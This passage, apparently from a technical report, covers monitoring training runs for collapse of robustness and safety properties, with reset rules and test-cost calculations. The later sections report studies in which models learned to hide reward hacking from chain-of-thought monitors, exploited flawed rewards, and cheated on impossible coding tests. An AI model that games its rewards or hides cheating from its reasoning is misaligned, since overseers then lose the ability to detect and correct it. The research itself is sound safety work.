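| PertAlign | Loss of robustness | About 50 batches | Almost none | One illustrated run | No rate given |
| Angle between attacks | Loss of robustness | 200 to 300 batches | About 10%, if measured every 50 batches | 3 collapses | No rate given |
| Surge in answer length | Loss of mathematical accuracy | About 190 steps | None | 2 models | No rate given |
| Training-inference mismatch | Loss of mathematical accuracy | About 0 steps | None if both programs' probabilities are logged | 1 main run | No rate given |
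| Wang's three-part rule | Agents stop completing tasks | 73, 53 and 13 steps | None | 3 collapses, 11 healthy runs | At most 1 in 11 |
| Effect of batch order | Grokking | 200 to 112,000 steps | 4 to 20% | 27 grokking runs | No rate given |
| Poor fit of answer probabilities | Grokking | Median 1,068 steps | One pass over 100 examples per reading | 5 grokking, 12 other runs | 50% |
| Growth of gradient cascades | Grokking | 100 to 200 epochs | Networks of several sizes | Six main network sizes | No rate given |

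The lead times are not strictly comparable because their end points differ. Wang counted to the start of a lasting period with almost no successes, while *SORA*'s lead time ends when two accuracy curves visibly separate. The compute estimates for the angle and the batch order assume that a training step needs one gradient computation without an attack and two with one-step adversarial training.

### How many alarms are real

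A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose that 5% of runs collapse, and that a detector raises an alarm in 90% of those and in 5% of healthy runs. Among 1,000 runs, 50 collapse and 45 of them trigger an alarm. Of the 950 healthy runs, about 48 do too. Only about half of all alarms are therefore real. In general, the share is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

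where π is the share of runs that collapse, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The same detector can be nearly useless or very reliable, depending on π:

| Share of runs that collapse | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 49% | 82% | 95% |

Pan's method without resets collapsed in half of its runs, so almost every alarm from such a detector would be worth acting on in that setting. A developer whose well-tested training method rarely collapses would see mostly false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a reference test, but not if it stops an expensive run.

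The false-alarm rate must also be measured per run, not per check. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run with 100 checks has a 63% chance of at least one. Showing that the rate per run is below 5% would take 59 healthy runs with no alarms. None of the signals in the table has been tested on that many healthy runs.

### Whether there is time to respond

For image classifiers, the lead times are too short for a person to act, so only an automatic response could be quick enough. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain one-step training took 33 minutes for 100 epochs, or about 20 seconds per epoch. At that speed, a lead time of 200 to 300 batches is 10 to 16 seconds, and a lead time of 50 batches is less than 3 seconds.

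If the cosine between attacks falls evenly from 0.79 to 0.32 over 250 batches, an alarm that triggers at 0.5 leaves fewer than 100 batches to respond. A higher threshold would give earlier warning but probably raise more false alarms.

Reinforcement learning is slower, and a warning 50 steps ahead may leave hours to respond. But judging a warning by how long it comes before the final failure can be misleading, because some remedies work only before the decline begins. In Wang's original 4B run, success began to fall about 40 steps before it reached zero. A warning 13 steps before the end would probably come after such a decline had begun.

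Zhang and colleagues' answer-length signal left more time to intervene. In the 4B model, first cutting the learning rate more than 90 steps after answer length surged was still early enough to prevent the collapse.

### New models and protective properties

All three collapses in Wang's test of the rule involved the same 4B model and the same household tasks, so the rule may fail on other models. It does not cover the 8B agents that collapsed under a separate prediction loss, because their attempts did not grow to the permitted length. The rule also requires a prediction score, which most training runs do not have.

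The grokking detectors have similar problems. Wang, Ying and Kanamori's rule detected 80% of grokking runs on one set of seeds but none on another, with the same task and network. Ping Wang's growth exponent crossed 1 in both tasks, but in opposite directions. Xu's batch-order measure worked more consistently, across three types of task and three network designs. A second signal in the same study, based on how much the weights' path concentrates in one direction, changed before grokking on two of the tasks but after it on the third.

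For alignment in language models, the most relevant candidate is the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient. In 2025, Arnold and Lörch reported that when they trained models on narrowly harmful data, the main change in behaviour came after the gradient norm peaked. Monitoring this signal would take almost no extra work, since developers usually log it anyway. But a developer can recognise a peak only once the norm has started to fall, and the norm can also peak in harmless training, for example when the learning rate changes.

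Another proposed internal sign of misalignment, the sudden turn in the adapter's weights, proved unreliable in Rao and colleagues' experiments, so the gradient peak may be unreliable too. Testing it properly would require many training runs on harmless data, to find out how often the peak appears when the model's behaviour stays the same.

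## How to monitor a training run

No known warning signal has a well-measured false-alarm rate, so developers who want to know whether a protective property has survived must measure it repeatedly during the run. A warning signal can prompt an extra test but shouldn't replace the scheduled ones.

### Decisions to make before the run

The experiments on collapse support the following procedure, which is a recommendation and not a description of what laboratories do.

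1. Choose a reference test that is stronger than the training signal. A classifier trained with one attack step needs at least PGD-10 during the run, and AutoAttack on the checkpoints that matter most. A chatbot needs both harmful and harmless requests, in the format and with the text generator that its users will have.
2. Fix the interval between tests. It determines how much training the developer could lose to an unnoticed collapse.
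3. Fix the size of the fall that counts as an alarm, using the ordinary variation in earlier healthy runs.
4. Keep checkpoints. Each should contain the optimiser's running statistics as well as the weights, so that training can resume properly.
5. Decide who may stop the run or return it to a checkpoint, and what will change before it restarts.

The threshold has to be set before the run starts, because someone who has already spent most of the budget has a strong reason to dismiss a low reading as noise.

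The oldest saved checkpoint should predate the start of any decline. In Wang's household-task experiments, the 4B agent's success began to fall about 40 steps before it reached zero. A developer who had kept checkpoints from only the last 20 steps would by then have had none from before the decline.

Who should have the authority to stop a run depends on how fast the property can disappear. In one-step training, software has to stop the run on its own, while reinforcement learning may leave enough time for a person on call to do it. That person should not need permission from whoever is responsible for the schedule, since a rollback always delays the schedule. Restarting the run without changes may be useless, as Dong and colleagues found when there was a mismatch between the text generator and the trainer.

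### What the tests cost in one-step training

Testing 1,000 pictures with PGD-10 once per epoch adds about 11% to the computation in Pan's one-step training. Pan trained on 49,000 pictures in batches of 128, or 383 batches per epoch. One-step training computes two gradients per picture, or 98,000 per epoch. PGD-10 computes ten gradients per picture and then runs a final pass to classify the altered picture. If we count that pass as a full gradient computation, which slightly overstates the amount of computation, the test takes 11,000 computations.

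The developer could instead test 128 pictures every 50 batches. That makes 7.7 tests per epoch and about 980 pictures, for almost the same total cost. The smaller tests are more frequent but less precise. If the true accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| | 1,000 pictures, once per epoch | 128 pictures, every 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
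| Extra computation | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| Standard error at 45% accuracy | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Longest gap between tests | 383 batches | 50 batches |

Suppose accuracy falls evenly from 45% to zero over 75 batches, about as fast as in Pan's closely measured run. After 13 batches, it has dropped 8 points. If an end-of-epoch test ran just before that point, the next test will run almost 400 batches after the fall began, long after accuracy reached zero.

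The frequent test needs a threshold higher than 8 points. Its standard error is 4.4 points, so a healthy network with a true accuracy of 45% would score more than 8 points too low in about 3% of tests. That is about 26 false alarms over the 766 tests in a 100-epoch run. A threshold of 20 points almost eliminates false alarms and would still detect the fall within about 85 batches of its start.

Combining the two tests would be better still. The small test could keep the 8-point threshold, and each alarm would trigger an immediate test on 1,000 pictures. Checking the 26 false alarms this way would take about as much computation as three extra epochs, or 3% of the run, and training would not need to stop for any of them.

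The test should draw its random numbers from a separate generator, because sharing one with training changes the run being measured. Before testing averaged weights, it is also necessary to recompute the running statistics that many image classifiers use to rescale their internal signals, since the old statistics no longer fit. Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance until he recomputed these statistics on 4,096 training pictures.

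### What the tests cost for a chatbot

Testing a chatbot during reinforcement learning can add relatively little computation, since training already generates so many answers. If each training step generates 1,024 answers and the developer tests 500 requests every 50 steps, the test adds about 1% to the number of answers, though the test answers must also be judged.

If a model refuses 88% of harmful requests, a test of 500 requests measures that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for a test of 40. Either test would reveal a fall of 55 points, but only the larger one could reliably detect a fall of 10. Rare misbehaviour takes more answers to detect, because even if none of 500 answers shows it, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (95% upper bound).

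### Stopping early or going back

The simplest response to a collapse is to stop training and keep the last checkpoint from before it. Wong and colleagues did this, detecting the collapse with a five-step attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch. The check adds less than 1% to the training compute. It needs no held-out images because catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too.

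With early stopping, plain FGSM training finished with 38.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack, and training with a step of 16/255 finished with 40.4%. Without it, both finished with 0.0%. The best one-step run that didn't collapse reached 46.1%. Stopping early therefore preserved most of the robustness but gave up any gains from the rest of the run.

Pan's reset rule lets training continue. The program keeps a running average of the weights w, updated after every batch:

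$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged weights and continues training. The rule needs no additional passes through the network because the benchmark's procedure already takes this measurement to choose the final checkpoint.

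After a reset, the program waits at least three epochs before another, because accuracy is usually still below its earlier best and could trigger a second reset immediately. It also stops after five resets, in case the average itself is deteriorating.

The choice of threshold mattered much more in one direction than in the other:

| Threshold | Accuracy under AutoAttack in each run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
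| 3 points | 50.4%, 49.9%, 50.5% | Two to five unnecessary resets per run |
| 5 points | 50.7%, 50.4%, 50.6%, 50.6% | As good as 8 points |
| 8 points | 50.2%, 50.4%, 50.6%, 50.6% | No run lost |
| 10 points | 7.9% | Reset came one epoch too late |
| 12 points | 50.4%, 7.8% | One of two runs lost |

The run that the 10-point rule failed to save used the same seed as one that the 8-point rule saved, with final accuracy of 50.6%. The two runs were identical up to epoch 18. In epoch 19, accuracy dropped by between 8 and 10 points, so only the 8-point rule reset the weights. The 10-point rule reset them an epoch later, when the average already included too much of the damage.

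This happens quickly. Weights from the most recent k batches make up 1 − 0.9995^k of the average, which is 17% after one epoch and 32% after two. By comparison, an unnecessary reset did almost no harm. When a developer is unsure where to set the threshold, too low is therefore safer than too high, although this evidence comes from only a few seeds.

A figure of 8 points does not transfer directly to other tasks. Pan's healthy CIFAR-10 networks scored about 55% under PGD-10, so 8 points was about a seventh of their accuracy. It would be two-fifths of the accuracy of a network that peaks at 20%.

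In a control experiment, Pan ignored the measurements and reset the weights of the same seed at epoch 18. The run finished at 50.0%, so the reset saves the run and the test only determines when to reset. But Pan could choose epoch 18 only because he already knew when this seed would collapse.

### When resetting fails

Resetting the weights to their average works only if the average is still robust. In plain FGSM training, the weights drift so steadily that the average drifts with them. Without its limit on resets, Pan's rule triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. With the limits in place, the run reached 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as Pan and Yao's benchmark reports for plain FGSM training when the best checkpoint is kept.

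Resetting also failed with a version of Pan's method that uses less compute. Robustness never stabilized, and it ended between 5% and 8% on all three seeds. In another run, robustness collapsed five times within 31 epochs, the permitted resets ran out, and the network finished at 7.5%.

The most worrying case is the collapsed classifier mentioned earlier, which still scored 59% on validation images but scored 7.6% on test images under AutoAttack. No threshold on the measured accuracy could have caught the collapse, because that accuracy didn't fall.

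Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution, and that no measurement on validation pictures can detect this kind of collapse. This is uncertain because the validation and test scores came from different attacks as well as different pictures, so the ten-step attack may have been too weak to reveal the collapse. A stronger attack on the same validation pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

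This network also classified 92.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly, while Pan's four healthy networks scored between 79% and 81%. A sudden rise in accuracy on unaltered pictures is easy to notice, and it is a good reason to run AutoAttack on fresh pictures before trusting the validation score.

### Keeping the monitor out of the objective

A reference test is informative because training does not optimise its score. If a developer adds that score to the reward, training can raise the score by making the test less accurate instead of improving the property it measures.

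Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can have another model read these steps for signs of cheating. If training also acts on the steps, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Google published an estimate of this effect in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The estimate comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

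Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The model would have mentioned 888 hacks at the start and about 800 at the end, while unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 460. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that cheating had fallen by a tenth.

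Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. The published figures are from the beginning and end of training, so they don't show whether the change was sudden.

Penalising only a model's final answer may still change what it writes in its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which penalising answers for mentioning a form of cheating also removed the mention from the reasoning. A developer who penalises answers because a monitor flagged them could therefore weaken a monitor that reads the reasoning.

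Reasoning can become uninformative even when no monitor affects training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the model was told to answer within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to judge two equally good answers and rewarded for preferring the one from Gemini. In a third, it was told to write working code but rewarded for programs that passed only some of the tests. Yan and Hewitt also trained control models with correct rewards.

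The models learned to exploit the flawed rewards in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was up to three times too long.

One of their scores for the monitor is

$$\text{score} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{flawed reward}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{correct reward})$$

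The average monitor score across models and tasks was 0.17. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all answers at random scores 0.25. The training rewards were deliberately extreme, since most real flaws don't reward the exact opposite of the instruction. But keeping the monitor out of the objective is not enough to make written reasoning a reliable reference test, so the developer also has to measure what the model does.

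Their remedy is to have a language model infer what the reward really favours from a sample of scored answers, and to add its description to the training prompts. This raised the monitor's scores by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, because the models began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning.

The reliability of written reasoning also varies between models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

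Choosing checkpoints is a weaker form of optimisation, but it can mislead in the same way. Picking the best of 100 checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy favours any checkpoint on which PGD-10 happens to fail. It favoured the collapsed network described earlier for this reason. Pan found that multiplying the PGD-10 score by the cosine between the two attack directions would have rejected that network. A more general safeguard is to reserve one test for the end of the run and not use it for any decisions before then.

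### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but a developer needs the cause to know what to change before restarting. Verma's handbook, based on reinforcement learning with one or a few graphics processors, recommends a first check for each symptom:

| Symptom | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Reward rises, test score falls | Each part of the reward, and what the model is actually doing |
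| Entropy collapses, then shoots up | Entropy, spread of rewards, answer length |
| Answers change after a speed-up | KL divergence from the 16-bit generator, changes in expert selection |
| Test results can't be reproduced | Number of samples, generation settings, how the program extracts answers |

The first symptom can last a long time. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The last is a reason to check whether the test itself is at fault. A comparison on 36 samples ranked models in a different order from one on 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500, so the smaller test could easily have put the models in the wrong order. Verma's rewards all came from programs that check answers, so this advice is less well tested for preference or safety training.

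### What laboratories report

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes training a model that handles text, images and sound. During reinforcement learning on image understanding, the team tracked the policy's entropy and the training-inference mismatch. The two rose together, and the model began to write garbled text. Training on that text made the model more likely to produce it.

The team responded with two filters. The first discards an answer if its entropy is more than a set number of standard deviations above the batch average. The second discards it if the generator and trainer disagree about any single token by more than a fixed amount:

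$$\big|\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t) - \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)\big| > \delta$$

The second filter is much more likely to remove long answers. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding δ, the filter removes about 10% of answers with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. The first filter's limit moves with the batch average, so it may remove nothing if every answer in the batch deteriorates equally. A developer who wants to detect a general decline should also compare the batch average with a fixed limit.

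These filters keep training stable, but they do not measure a protective property. System cards, which laboratories publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, come closer to doing so. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before deployment, including tests for reward hacking and a broad assessment of alignment.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary, describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview that were kept separate from the training environments. One test gave the model impossible programming problems. This is a good reference test because any apparent solution must be a cheat, so nobody has to interpret the model's intentions. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

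These figures compare released models, so they can't show when the cheating appeared during training. A developer could find out by giving the same impossible problems to checkpoints saved throughout the run.
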